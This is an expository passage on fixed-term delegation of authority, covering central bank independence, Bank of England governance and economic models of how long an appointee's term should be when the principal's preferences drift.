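# Delegating authority for a fixed term when preferences may change

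## What it means to hand over authority for a fixed term

In a fixed-term delegation, a government, firm or person gives someone else the authority to make certain decisions for a set period and gives up most of its power to interfere until the period ends. Central banks, constitutional courts and many regulators work this way. This makes decisions more predictable for the people they affect than if each new minister could start afresh. But whoever granted the authority may want something different long before the term ends.

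The governor of the Bank of England is one example. On 20 December 2019 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister in Britain's Conservative government, announced that Andrew Bailey would serve as governor for eight years from 16 March 2020 (Parallel Parliament, 2019). Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, a little over halfway through Bailey's term (House of Commons Library, *General election 2024 results*, 2026). In July 2026, when Bailey had about twenty months left, Andy Burnham became the fifth prime minister of the 2020s and appointed a new chancellor the same day (The National, *Rebel defence minister Healey handed keys to UK Treasury*, 2026). Neither Labour prime minister had helped choose the governor, and neither could dismiss him for setting interest rates they disliked.

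Economists and political scientists call the party that hands over a decision the principal, and the party that receives the authority the agent. At the Bank of England, the agent is the governor, though he shares interest-rate decisions with a Monetary Policy Committee. The principal is harder to identify. The chancellor picked Bailey as governor, but Parliament wrote the law under which he serves, and in a speech quoted in LBC's *Central banks face ‘serious challenge’ from populism, says Bank of England boss*, Bailey traced the Bank's legitimacy to "a parliamentary delegation". The public, which pays the mortgages, is a third candidate. A modeller has to choose one of these as the principal, and the choice often determines whether a given grant of authority looks sensible or excessive.

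An agent is independent if the principal cannot instruct it during the term or remove it for its decisions. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020), which compares British and American law, lists four possible pillars of central bank independence. Two closely match this definition: institutional independence (the executive may not give the bank orders) and personal independence (the law protects the officeholder's appointment, tenure and dismissal). The other two are secure finances and an entrenched declaration of independence. The Bank of England has never had such a declaration.

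The term is the period for which the principal grants authority. A term limit caps how many terms one person may serve. In *The Optimal Length of Political Terms*, Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada (2020) warn against confusing the two. The *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, sets both. A governor may serve only one eight-year term, and a deputy governor may serve up to two five-year terms.

Standing authority is permission to act repeatedly without approval for each act. Independent agents have it, but so do many agents with no independence. A purchasing manager, for example, may spend the firm's money every day without asking, yet could be dismissed tomorrow. An AI agent, a software system that acts on someone's behalf, can hold the same kind of permission.

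### Whose preferences are uncertain

A principal about to sign such a grant may not know what it will want in five years, and it may not know what the agent wants either. The phrase "preference uncertainty" tends to blur the difference between the two.

A principal's wishes can change because the same people change their minds. Alesina and Tabellini (2004), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, give the example of how American views on foreign policy changed after 11 September 2001. They think views on monetary policy are much steadier, since most people would agree in advance that a central bank should control inflation with some room to stabilise output. This is part of their case for delegating monetary policy and keeping foreign policy under political control. Wishes can also change because somebody else takes over the office, as happened to Bailey's principal in 2024, if the government is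 the principal. A lasting change of either sort is preference drift. When the change comes through an election, its size depends on polarization, the distance between what the rival parties want. Schultz (2003), in *Information, polarization and delegation in democracy*, treats the future electorate's preferences and the future distance between the parties as separate unknowns.

Uncertainty about the agent is a more familiar worry. An agent may have a bias, meaning a systematic gap between what it wants and what the principal wants. A bias the principal knows about is a drawback but involves no uncertainty. Uncertainty arises when a candidate's record is thin or the job is new. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) uses the term "bureaucratic drift" for the possibility that policy ends up different from what the legislature wanted. The name is confusing here, because in bureaucratic drift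 the agency departs from what the legislature still wants, whereas in preference drift the principal's wishes change and the agent may do exactly what everyone expected on the day of appointment.

Uncertainty about what an appointee wants now and uncertainty about how those preferences will change call for different remedies. A government can read a candidate's old speeches to learn about their current views, but it has no such record of what they will want as chancellor six years later.

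### Ideal points and the quadratic loss

Most of the formal work puts decisions on a line. Each party has an ideal point, the position on the line that it would most like, and suffers a loss that grows with the distance between that point and the decision. The usual choice is the quadratic loss. If the decision is x and the ideal point is p, then

loss = (x − p)²

Suppose the decision is an interest rate and the principal's ideal rate is 3%. A rate of 4% gives the principal a loss of 1, and a rate of either 5% or 1% gives a loss of 4. Doubling the gap quadruples the loss, and errors of the same size in either direction are equally bad. Economists like this function mainly because it keeps the algebra simple. It also implies that the principal dislikes gambles. A decision certain to miss by 2 percentage points gives a loss of 4, while a coin toss between a perfect decision and one that misses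 by 4 gives an average loss of 8, although the average miss is the same.

Now suppose the principal's ideal point next year will be either 2% or 6%, with even odds. If the principal keeps the decision, it will set whichever rate it then wants. If it delegates, the agent will set the rate the agent prefers, whatever the principal then wants.

Adaptability and predictability describe the outcome. Adaptability is how closely decisions follow the principal's current preferences, and its shortfall is the average squared distance between the decision and the principal's ideal point at that moment. Predictability is how well people can foresee decisions when the authority is granted. Its shortfall is the variance of the decision, which is the average squared distance between the decision and the best forecast made at the time of the grant.

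| Who decides next year | Possible rates | Shortfall in adaptability | Shortfall in predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | 2% or 6% | 0 | 4 |
| An agent known to want 4% | 4% | 4 | 0 |
| An agent known to want 5% | 5% | 5 | 0 |
| An agent who wants 3% or 5%, with even odds | 3% or 5% | 5 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the principal swaps one shortfall for the other. Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how much the principal values predictability, which may matter to it because firms and households borrow, build and sign contracts based on what they expect. Let w be the weight it puts on predictability relative to adaptability. Keeping the decision gives a weighted shortfall of 4w, and handing it to the 4% agent gives one of 4, so delegation is better if w is above 1. For delegation to be better with the agent known to want 5%, w must exceed 1.25. With the agent whose wishes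 are unknown, w must exceed about 1.67, even though the shortfall in adaptability is 5 in both cases.

The general rule behind the third column, for an agent who takes no notice of the principal's later wishes, is

average loss = Var(p) + Var(x) + (average x − average p)²

where Var stands for variance. The first term is the principal's uncertainty about itself, the second is its uncertainty about the agent, and the last is the square of the agent's expected bias. Better vetting can shrink the second and third terms. It does nothing to the first, which stays at 4 in this example however saintly the agent. And Var(x) counts against the principal twice over, since an agent with unknown wishes is both a poor match and hard to forecast. The arithmetic does assume that the agent never responds to the principal's change of heart. Real agents sometimes do, particularly when they fear for their jobs.

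### How a grant stops binding

No choice of agent removes the risk of preference drift, so the principal can only limit how long or how strictly the grant binds. The grant can stop binding when it expires, when the agent is removed, or when the principal uses an override, the power to reverse a decision during the term. Using an override usually has drawbacks.

The Bank of England took a long time to settle its rules on expiry. Until 1946 its governors had no statutory term, and Montagu Norman served from 1920 to 1944, through eleven chancellorships, as Salib and Skinner recount. The 1998 Act set a five-year term that the government could renew, which gave it leverage over governors. In 2008, during the financial crisis, people openly speculated about whether the governor, Mervyn King, would get a second term after quarrels with the prime minister and the chancellor. The prime minister reluctantly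 agreed to one. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, argued that a single non-renewable term would insulate governors from such pressure, and in 2012, when he was prime minister, Parliament legislated for a single eight-year term. A governor who hopes for reappointment is therefore less independent than the length of the term suggests, but removing that hope meant that later governments had to wait three years longer for a governor's term to end.

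Removal puts a different person in charge before the term is up. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank may remove a governor with the chancellor's consent. The grounds are missing meetings of the Bank's governing board for more than three months without the board's permission, bankruptcy, or being "unable or unfit" to do the job. The chancellor can block a dismissal but cannot start one, and disagreement over interest rates is not a ground for removal. A governor may also resign, but that is the agent's choice and gives the principal no control.

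An override replaces the agent's decision but leaves the agent in place. Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, direct monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. As of 2020, no government had used this power or any of the Treasury's other three powers to direct the Bank, according to Salib and Skinner. The powers may still influence policy, because a governor who expects an override can avoid it by conceding first.

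Salib and Skinner give an example of a principal without a usable override. In the autumn of 2007 the chancellor, Alistair Darling, thought the Bank of England was far too slow in lending to a banking system short of cash, and asked Treasury officials whether he could order it to act. Parliament later gave the Treasury a specific power to direct the Bank in crises that put public money at risk. Salib and Skinner argue that such powers, if narrow and written down in advance, may protect a central bank better than a system like the American one, where the law provides little formal override and presidents pressure the bank informally.

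The legislature can still repeal the whole arrangement. When Nigel Lawson proposed independence for the Bank of England to Margaret Thatcher in 1988, he conceded that any later government could undo it, but expected the damage to market confidence to deter them. In practice, then, independence depends on how much delay, embarrassment or extra borrowing cost a principal must accept to get its way before the term ends.

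### The older argument for delegating

Economists long justified independent central banks by a problem that arises even when a government's preferences don't change. A government promises low inflation, and firms and workers fix wages on that basis. Once wages are fixed, a burst of inflation would lower their real value and raise employment, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Firms and workers expect this and set higher wages at the start, so the country ends up with more inflation and no more jobs. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who puts more weight on stable inflation than society does. Such a banker lets employment swing too much when large supply shocks hit, and Rogoff showed that the ideal extra weight is therefore large but finite. In this argument, the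 banker is appointed because of this bias, and the government's incentive changes in a way it can predict perfectly while its underlying goals stay the same.

The models of fixed-term delegation that follow mostly do not rely on Rogoff's argument. Governments also delegate to courts and safety regulators, which face no obvious equivalent of the temptation to inflate. The argument also applies to areas where delegation is rare. Alesina and Tabellini point out that tax and spending policy is full of similar temptations, yet societies hardly ever hand it to independent officials.

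### Too much delegation, by which standard

Over-delegation means exceeding some benchmark for how many decisions to hand over, or for how long. The term means very little unless the benchmark is named.

Economists most often judge delegation by the welfare of society. Alesina and Tabellini describe this standard as the allocation of tasks that every citizen would choose behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing what position in society they would hold. A government's own interest is a different standard, and the two can conflict. Suppose the typical voter wants policy at 5 on a line, the governing party wants 3 and the opposition wants 7. Each party has an even chance of winning the next election, and everyone's loss is the square of the distance between the policy they want and the policy they get. If nobody delegates, policy after the election will be 3 or 7. The voter loses 4 either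 way, and the governing party expects to lose 8 (nothing if it wins, 16 if it doesn't). If the only available agent would set policy at 2, delegating cuts the governing party's expected loss to 1 but raises the voter's to 9. The government serves its own interest by delegating, but it delegates too much by the voter's standard. With an agent at 5 instead, both would gain. The claim that governments delegate too much and for too long uses society's welfare as its benchmark, so it could be true of a government that has judged its own interests correctly.

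Laboratory experiments allow a third standard. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, they can calculate which choice would have earned a participant the most money on average. Nobody can do this for a real government, because its losses have no agreed unit. But the calculation counts only money, so a participant who gladly pays a little to avoid a decision, or to keep it, appears to have made an error.

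## Models of how long a term should be

An agent who shares the principal's preferences when appointed may disagree sharply with them six years later. Short terms limit the resulting losses, but each new appointment brings other losses, such as the expense of finding a candidate and the harm to firms when policy changes. In models of term length, the best term minimizes the sum of these losses. The Federalist Papers, in a passage on elections that Gersbach and colleagues quote, doubted that the right frequency was "susceptible of any precise calculation". Under a few strong assumptions, however, the best term can be calculated in a few lines.

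### A formula for the best term

The following illustration does not come from a published model, but it contains the trade-off that most of them share. A principal appoints an agent whose ideal point is the same as its own. The agent's ideal point then stays where it is, while the principal's moves up or down by a random amount each period. These moves average zero, have variance s² and do not depend on one another. Mathematicians call such a path a random walk. The moves never wear off, so the expected squared gap between principal and agent grows by s² every period. It is 0 in the first period, s² in the second, and (T − 1)s² in the last period of a term that runs for T periods, which gives an average of s²(T − 1)/2. If each appointment costs K, in the same units as the loss, that adds K/T per period. So

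average loss per period = s²(T − 1)/2 + K/T

A longer term raises the first part and lowers the second. The loss is lowest where the two effects of a slightly longer term cancel out, which happens when s²/2 = K/T², or

T = √(2K/s²)

With s² = 1 and K = 8, the best term is 4 periods, with an average loss of 3.5. Terms of 1 and 16 periods both give an average loss of 8. For the one-period term, the loss is all appointment costs, while for the sixteen-period term, 7.5 of it is mismatch. Quadrupling K doubles the best term, while doubling s, the typical size of a move, halves it.

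A constant bias that the principal knows about does not change the best term length. If the agent always wants a policy b units above the principal's wishes at the time of appointment, the bias adds b² to the expected loss in each period, whatever T is. A large enough bias is a reason not to delegate at all, but it does not justify a shorter term in this set-up.

The loss also changes slowly near its lowest point. A term of 2 or 8 periods instead of 4 raises the average loss from 3.5 to 4.5. A principal who misjudges K by a factor of four gets the term wrong by only a factor of two, so the added loss is moderate.

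### If preferences drift back

Whether the drift is permanent matters far more. Suppose instead that the principal's ideal point varies around a fixed average, with a long-run variance of 1, and that on average half of any deviation remains in the next period. The expected squared gap is then 0 in the first period of the term, 1 in the second, 1.5 in the third and 1.75 in the fourth, and it keeps rising toward a limit of 2. After k periods it is 2(1 − 0.5^k), and with K = 8 the average loss over the term is 2 + (4 + 4 × 0.5^T)/T.

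| Length of term (periods) | Average loss if drift is permanent | Average loss if preferences return to an average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.06 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 2.25 |

In the right-hand column, the loss keeps falling as the term lengthens, so the principal should appoint one agent and never replace them. A new appointment reduces the squared gap from about 2 to 0, but this benefit halves every period (2, then 1, then 0.5) and totals only 4, less than the loss of 8 that the appointment adds. If each appointment added a loss of 2 instead, the best term would be two or three periods, with an average loss of 1.5. So when preferences return to an average, an unlimited term is best only if each appointment adds a large enough loss.

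A principal in this position should not match the agent to its current wishes anyway. An agent fixed at the principal's long-run average preference would have an expected squared gap of 1 in every period, half the level that the matched agent's gap approaches in the table.

The two columns are identical for terms of one and two periods, so someone who had watched preferences for no more than two periods could not tell whether the best term was four periods or forever.

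### Election surprises and conservative bankers

In the formula, K doesn't depend on how long the previous agent served, but some costs of an appointment grow with the length of the previous term. Suppose the only cost is surprise, measured as the squared distance between the new policy and the one people expected at the start of the previous term. If preferences follow a random walk, the expected surprise after T periods is s²T, or s² per period whatever the term. Longer terms would then bring fewer but larger surprises, and the total over time would stay the same.

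Elections can produce surprises whose size doesn't depend on the time since the last election. If one party wants an interest rate of 2% and its rival wants 6%, and each has an even chance of winning, the expected squared surprise is 4 at every election. A central banker whose term spans several elections spares the economy some of these surprises. In the speech *Thank You, John*, Waller (2025), a member of the board of the US Federal Reserve, traces this concern to a 1987 model by the economist Alberto Alesina. In that model, the parties disagree about how much inflation to accept for the sake of employment, the winner sets monetary policy, and the gap between the winner's policy and the expected one makes output and inflation more volatile. Waller wondered why any society would choose full electoral accountability if it caused so much volatility.

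*Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths* (Waller and Walsh, 1996) considers both sides of the trade-off. It describes a central bank's independence by its partisanship and the length of the banker's term. Long terms reduce the effect of electoral surprises on the economy. But if society's preferences can shift permanently, terms that are too long leave monetary policy to a banker whose views society no longer shares. This argument for a limited term therefore corresponds to the middle column of the table, where mismatch keeps growing.

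They also find that the best term is longer when the appointee is a conservative banker, in Rogoff's sense of someone who cares more than society does about stable inflation. A known bias had no effect on the term in the illustration, but there the delegate wanted a policy a fixed distance from society's. A conservative banker differs from society in how strongly they respond to unemployment. If society's preferences change mostly over how much unemployment to tolerate, successive conservative bankers will set much the same policy, so there is less to gain by replacing them.

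In the illustration, each new banker might move policy only a quarter as far as society's ideal point has moved. After a shift of 4 units, keeping the old banker would then leave a squared gap of 16. A new one would move policy by 1 unit and leave a squared gap of 9, so the replacement would remove only seven sixteenths of the loss. With s² = 1 and K = 8, the best term rises from 4 periods to about 6. This calculation holds K fixed, but similar conservative bankers also cause smaller surprises when one replaces another, which weakens the case for long terms. The net effect is a longer term in Waller and Walsh's model of inflation and output, but this does not follow from the arithmetic alone.

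Their conservative banker, unlike Rogoff's, also lowers average inflation without necessarily making output more volatile. Walsh (2005) points out in *Central bank independence* that researchers who compared countries found no relationship between independence and swings in output.

In *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, Waller and Walsh take the banker's conservatism as given when they look for the best term. Lin (1998), in a comment printed in 1999, objects that a society able to choose the term would presumably choose the banker too, and uses the same framework to find the best conservatism and the best term together. The earlier result, that conservative bankers should serve longer, sounds like advice to a country that already has a conservative banker, but if the country is choosing both, the term is also a reason to pick one kind of banker over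 another.

Lin finds that the connection disappears under a contract that rewards or penalises the banker according to inflation, and also under an inflation target. Both arrangements adjust to economic circumstances. The best degree of conservatism is then 1 on Lin's scale, whatever the length of the term, and long service can still be best. A country that can write such a contract doesn't need to offset a long term by choosing a banker with unusual preferences.

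These models assume that whoever picks the banker wants what is best for society. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) instead study a government that picks the banker to improve its own chances of re-election.

### Why larger swings can mean longer terms

In the formula, larger movements in preferences shorten the best term. Gersbach and colleagues find instead that the best term for elected politicians gets longer as swings in the electorate become larger or more frequent.

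Their model has two parties at fixed positions, one on the left and one on the right, and an election every T periods. Voters dislike policies far from their ideal points, and their loss is quadratic in the distance. They also dislike incompetent or discredited politicians, and every office-holder has some chance each period of permanent damage, for instance from a scandal. Finally, voters bear a cost of c for each unit that policy moves, which covers things like dismantling old facilities and retraining staff. The paper's examples include Brexit and Obamacare. The median voter, who decides the election, usually keeps the same ideal point from one period to the next, but occasionally it jumps to a random position within a fixed range centred midway between the parties.

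Because changing policy is costly, both parties choose policies somewhat more moderate than their ideal points and keep to them in office. This cost also protects incumbents, since the median voter re-elects an undamaged incumbent unless that voter's ideal point has moved more than c/2 past the midpoint, on the challenger's side.

Suppose the right-wing party's policy is at 1, the left-wing party's is at −1, and c is 0.5. The right is in office when the median voter's ideal point jumps to −0.5. This voter would lose 2.25 per period under the right and 0.25 under the left. Switching to the left moves policy by 2 units, which imposes a one-time loss of 1 on everyone. The median voter votes for the left because the switch reduces their loss by 2 in every period. A voter whose ideal point is always 0 loses 1 per period under either party, so the switch only adds the one-time loss of 1.

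Gersbach and colleagues define welfare in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about how larger swings in opinion affect the best term length. Ex-ante welfare is judged from the position of a voter who is permanently at 0. They defend this by suggesting that the spread of opinion in society may be stable even though the deciding voter changes between elections, partly through noise. By this measure, larger swings cause more changes of government that cost money and bring policy no closer to the middle, so longer terms are better. Interim welfare measures how far policy is from the median voter's ideal point at each moment. By this measure, a change of government can bring policy closer to what people now want. Once swings are large enough to unseat undamaged incumbents, a further increase shortens the best term or leaves it unchanged.

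So the result does not really contradict the formula, because the two rest on different definitions of the principal. Under ex-ante welfare, the principal is in effect a voter whose wishes never change, so shifts in the median voter needlessly reduce welfare. Under interim welfare, the principal's wishes do change, and the effect runs in the same direction as in the illustration. Anyone applying the model to the Bank of England would have to decide, without help from the model, whether the 2024 election revealed a lasting change in what Britain wanted from monetary policy or just moved power between two parties while the public's wishes stayed the same.

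It also differs on why long terms are harmful. Under ex-ante welfare, the harm comes from voters being stuck with damaged politicians, not from preference drift. The best term is therefore longer for candidates who face close scrutiny before taking office, and Gersbach and colleagues give the US Supreme Court as an example. If policy changes cost nothing, the shortest possible term is best by the ex-ante measure. An extension adds a fixed cost for each election, which comes to K/T per period, as in the illustration, and also favours longer terms.

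Apart from court appointments, the model covers elected politicians who are each tied to a party and can be re-elected indefinitely. A government choosing a central banker can also look for a moderate, and it may not have to change policy when the term ends.

### Time to earn trust

Another possible source of K is the time a new agent needs to earn a reputation. In *Stable delegation in an unstable environment*, Colombo and Merzoni (2007) criticize Waller and Walsh, and Lin, for assuming the benefits of long-term delegation rather than deriving them. In their own model, the agent deals repeatedly with a third party, who decides each period whether to trust the agent. For a central bank, the third party is the private sector, which may or may not believe the inflation target. An agent who abuses this trust gains once, but is not trusted again for the rest of the term.

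A few agents are trustworthy by nature, but the third party cannot tell which. An untrustworthy agent therefore has a reason to behave well while much of the term remains, since this leaves the third party unsure whether it is trustworthy. Towards the end, the agent has less to gain from a good reputation and starts to abuse trust with some probability. The length of this final phase doesn't depend on the length of the term. If the term is shorter than this phase, nobody ever trusts the agent. If it is longer, the principal bears roughly the same loss once per agent, so longer terms reduce the average loss per unit of time.

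However, the principal's needs may change. Each period there is some chance of a shock that moves the principal's preferred type of agent to a random point on a circle. A second shock leaves the existing agent no worse matched, on average, than the first did. Mismatch therefore levels off, as in the right-hand column of the table, and the best term can be unlimited.

A newly chosen agent avoids the loss from mismatch until the next shock. Provided that trust is worth more per period than mismatch losses, the principal should never replace the agent if the loss from building a reputation is at least as large as the mismatch loss avoided over the expected time until that shock. Otherwise the best term is finite.

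Under Colombo and Merzoni's formula, the best term can first shorten and then lengthen as shocks become more frequent. Suppose trust is valuable enough to be worth having, and building a reputation costs one and a half times what a badly matched agent costs in a period. If the chance of a shock is 10% per period, the best term is seven periods. At 50% it is four. At two-thirds or above it is unlimited, because a replacement would soon be as badly matched as the agent they replaced. When building a reputation costs little compared with mismatch, more frequent shocks only make the best term shorter.

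Larger shocks make a badly matched agent more harmful to the principal, so they shorten the best term. If the harm is too great, the principal stops relying on trust and appoints a new agent every period.

Colombo and Merzoni predict shorter terms for officials in countries with more polarized politics, because in their model polarization increases the loss from keeping someone who suits the last government but not this one. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that polarization makes longer terms better, because in their model policy shifts further when the government changes, which increases the loss from each change. Both effects are likely to be present in a real institution, so a statistic about polarization can't be used by itself to tell whether the institution's terms are too long.

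In Colombo and Merzoni's model, the principal cannot rehire an agent or renegotiate the term. The model therefore fits the current Bank of England governorship, which has a single eight-year term, better than the renewable posts that preceded it. A principal who can renew may get some of the benefits of a long relationship without promising one, although the same economists found in earlier work that a firm promise can still be worth making.

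### Boards whose members change one at a time

A principal with a single agent can only keep or replace that agent. Many central banks and courts have several members whose terms end on different dates, which allows more gradual change.

Lindner (2000), in *Long term appointment of central bankers*, explains why central bank boards have a reputation for moderation even though current and former governments chose their members. In the model, sudden changes in the political mood, which Lindner calls "zeitgeist shocks", shift the electorate's preferences, and the board's median member decides policy. Suppose the three members of a board reflect the public mood when each was appointed, which was 3, 5 and, most recently, 9. The board sets policy at 5, although a government elected today would choose 9. Longer terms keep more members from earlier moods on the board, which makes policy more moderate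 but also makes the board more likely to lose touch with what the electorate wants now.

*Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board* (Waller 1998) models how parties bargain over appointments, which Lindner's trade-off does not depend on. The board has three seats, each member serves three periods, and one seat comes free every period. As in the United States, a president nominates members and a senate confirms them. One party wants policy at 0 and the other wants it at 1. If no one fills the vacancies, the board eventually disappears and the president's party regains control of policy.

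In the simplest version, policy eventually stops changing, whichever party wins elections. If the party that wants a policy of 1 has a 45% chance of winning each presidential election, the board settles at 0.45 after a period of adjustment. The confirming party can always refuse a nominee and leave seats vacant. But there will have been another election by the time the board is empty, so either party can only expect an average policy of 0.45 if it refuses. A president who wants 1 therefore cannot get a nominee above 0.45 confirmed, and a president who wants 0 cannot get one below it, so both propose the same person.

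The result requires four conditions: elections are frequent compared with board terms, each party's chance of winning stays constant, parties are indifferent to risk, and different parties always control the presidency and the senate. Waller then drops these conditions one at a time.

If elections occur only every three periods, a president who has just won knows that the same party will still hold the presidency when a deadlocked board runs out of members. The president can therefore insist on a more partisan nominee. This advantage fades as the next election approaches, and nominees become more moderate. In simulations of this case, the standard deviation of policy was still less than a quarter of what it would have been if the election winner had set policy directly. Nominees also become more partisan if the party in power is likely to win again. Longer board terms reduce this problem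 by pushing the consequences of a deadlock further into the future, though Waller accepts that they also reduce accountability.

Surprisingly, risk aversion makes policy more variable. A confirming party that fears an uncertain future will accept a worse nominee to avoid it, and the president can take advantage of that fear. This is a problem for the perfectly stable benchmark, because most of this literature uses quadratic loss, which implies risk aversion. A staggered board also gives little protection against a party that keeps winning, since a party that controls both the presidency and the senate can appoint pure partisans.

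Waller says that the benchmark preserves accountability because the winner of each election nominates the next member. This accountability is rather thin, since voters can change who nominates but policy stays at 0.45 whatever they do. In the terms used for single agents, the board gains complete predictability by giving up any response to the latest election. The published version, *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (Waller, 2000), keeps the main comparison, in which a board smooths policy relative to direct control by elected officials. In the 2025 speech, Waller said that the Federal Reserve has this kind of structure today, with long, staggered terms, and stressed that in the model no one can remove a board member early.

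### Choosing an actual number of years

To turn these models into a number of years, a government needs values for costs that nobody has measured on a common scale. Working backwards in the illustration, an eight-year term for the governor of the Bank of England is best if K, the cost of an appointment, is 32 times s², the yearly variance of drift in what the principal wants. A five-year term is best if K is 12.5 times s². Moving from five years to eight therefore makes sense only if appointments are about two and a half times as costly, relative to drift, as the old term implied. But Parliament's change in 2012 had much more to do with a governor's hope of reappointment, which the formula leaves out.

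The models are more useful for arguing about whether terms should be longer or shorter. Someone who wants longer terms because politics has become more volatile should be able to say whether the volatility reflects lasting changes in what people want, and how much it costs to switch policy each time power changes hands. Gersbach and colleagues offer a good argument for longer terms if the volatility is mostly noise and switching is costly, but if the changes are lasting, Waller and Walsh's concern about permanent shifts favors shorter terms. Claims about the best term are hard to assess without these details.

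A model can get even the direction of an effect wrong if it describes its agents badly. Ainsley argues in *The Politics of Central Bank Appointments* that the standard case for conservative bankers with long terms relies on false assumptions about central bankers' preferences and the economic conditions they face. In Ainsley's model, delegation to an independent bank is less effective when monetary uncertainty is high. Gersbach and colleagues suggest fitting their model to data, which would at least show whether plausible costs of policy change are large enough to matter.

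## A model in which governments delegate too much and for too long

The government of the day sets an independent agent's term in law and appoints the agent, but it may be out of office long before the term ends. Most calculations of the best term assume that whoever sets it wants what is best for society. Hefeker (2018), in *Political polarization, term length and too much delegation*, examines what a government that may lose office gains by handing decisions to such an agent. The model combines uncertain elections, uncertain future preferences, polarized parties and an agent who serves for a term. Both governments and society must trade predictability against adaptability. Hefeker finds that governments tend to delegate too much and for too long from society's point of view.

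### An agent as insurance

A party that might lose the next election can insure itself by appointing an agent whom its rival cannot direct. Under quadratic loss, a party with an even chance of being governed by a rival 4 units away prefers any certain policy within about 2.8 units of its own ideal point to that risk. Because the party chooses the agent, it can usually get a policy closer than that.

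The political scientist Terry Moe made this argument about American agencies without a formal model. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) summarizes his reasoning. A group that wins power can design an agency however it likes, but its opponents may control that agency after the next election. So the group protects the agency in advance by writing a detailed mandate, hiring professionals who will guard their own autonomy, restricting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. These protections also get in the way of the group that wrote them. Moe thought this explained why so many agencies look badly designed.

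### Two parties and a moving public

The example below uses invented numbers and does not reproduce Hefeker's equations. One party stands 2 units to the left of the median voter and the other 2 units to the right, so polarization is 4. An election comes before every period, and each party wins half the time. Each period, the ideal points of both parties and all voters move by the same random amount. These moves average zero and have a variance of 3, so by period t the accumulated drift has a variance of 3t.

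Before the first election, the governing party can appoint an agent whose ideal point matches its own on that day. The agent then keeps policy there for the whole term, however opinion changes. After the term, whichever party holds office sets policy. Everyone also dislikes unpredictable policy, which lowers their payoff by half the variance of policy, as assessed on the day authority is granted.

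With delegation, the governing party's only loss in period t is 3t, from drift. Without delegation, the rival governs half the time and sets policy 4 away from the party's ideal point, for an average loss of 8. Policy also has a variance of 4 from uncertainty about who will win and 3t from drift. Half of this variance adds 2 + 1.5t to the loss, for a total of 10 + 1.5t.

Society's loss here is the median voter's loss. Under delegation, the agent starts 2 units from that voter, so the loss is 4 + 3t. Without delegation, the party in office is always 2 units away on one side or the other, so the loss is 4 plus the same 2 + 1.5t, or 6 + 1.5t.

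| Period | Government's loss with delegation | Government's loss without | Society's loss with delegation | Society's loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 15 |
| 7 | 21 | 20.5 | 25 | 16.5 |

The government wants the agent to serve for six periods, while society wants a term of only one period. Over a six-period term, the government gains 28.5 compared with no delegation, while society loses 19.5 and the rival party loses 67.5.

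Drift under the agent harms the government and the median voter equally, and so does unpredictability. They differ only in whether they benefit from insurance against the rival party taking power. Delegation spares the governing party an expected loss of 8 per period from the chance that its rival will rule. The median voter gains nothing from this insurance, because for them a policy 2 units to the right is no better than a coin toss between 2 units to the right and 2 to the left. If nobody minded unpredictability, the government would still want to delegate for two periods, and the median voter would not want to delegate. If the loss from unpredictability equaled the full variance of policy, both would want the agent to stay forever, because drift would then be equally harmful with or without delegation.

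The same calculation shows how a government could delegate too much, as opposed to for too long. Suppose the term must be one period and the government chooses only which policy areas to delegate. The government gains from delegating any area in which the variance of drift is below 20 per period, but society gains only if it is below 4. The government therefore delegates areas with a variance between 4 and 20, against society's interest.

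Measuring society's welfare differently need not change its preference for delegating for one period. In the two-faction model of Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, welfare is a weighted average of the factions' utilities, plus a term for bias. If we average the two parties' losses with equal weight here, instead of using the median voter's loss, each of society's figures above rises by 4, with or without delegation, so society still prefers one period.

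### An agent in the middle

If the agent starts at the median voter's ideal point instead of the governing party's, the government loses 4 + 3t with delegation and society loses 3t. Both gain from delegating for three periods and are indifferent about a fourth, so the government no longer delegates excessively.

Everyone gains equally from an agent at the median because quadratic loss depends only on the average gap between policy and a person's ideal point and on how much that gap varies. When two parties alternate with even odds, policy is at the median on average. Such an agent keeps that average but removes the swings, so the opposition gains as much as the government. Society's preferred term also gets longer, so a neutral agent should have a longer appointment than a partisan one.

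However, the government wouldn't choose this agent, because it gains 9 from a neutral agent and 28.5 from its own. It would have to be forced to accept a neutral one, for example by needing the opposition's consent, as in Waller's model of policy boards. Hefeker acknowledges that an independent agent may well be closer to the median voter than the parties are, if the voter sits between two ideologically committed parties. Whether delegation to a real institution is excessive therefore depends a good deal on who picks the agent.

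### Less polarization

Halving the distance between the parties, with the agent again at the governing party's ideal point, cuts the government's preferred term from six periods to one and society's from one to none. Doubling the original distance raises them to 26 and 5. Both cut-off points grow with the square of polarization, and the government's is always five times society's. Lower polarization therefore reduces the excess delegation, but doesn't eliminate it until the parties are less than about 0.8 units from the median, where neither the government nor society wants to delegate.

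As polarization increases, the best term for society becomes somewhat longer, but it remains shorter than the one the government chooses. Gersbach and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for elected offices.

A later paper, *Policy Rules and Political Polarization* (Hefeker and Neugart, 2024), models a rule that binds whoever governs next, which is closely related to delegating to an agent. Before an election, the incumbent chooses between full discretion, a binding rule that fixes policy, and a contingent rule that a government may suspend after a bad enough shock. The winner then governs under that regime. One party has a more ambitious output target than the other. Firms and households expect an ambitious government to pursue an expansive policy, and their expectations cancel its effect on output, leaving only its drawbacks. A binding rule prevents this but leaves the government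 unable to respond to shocks.

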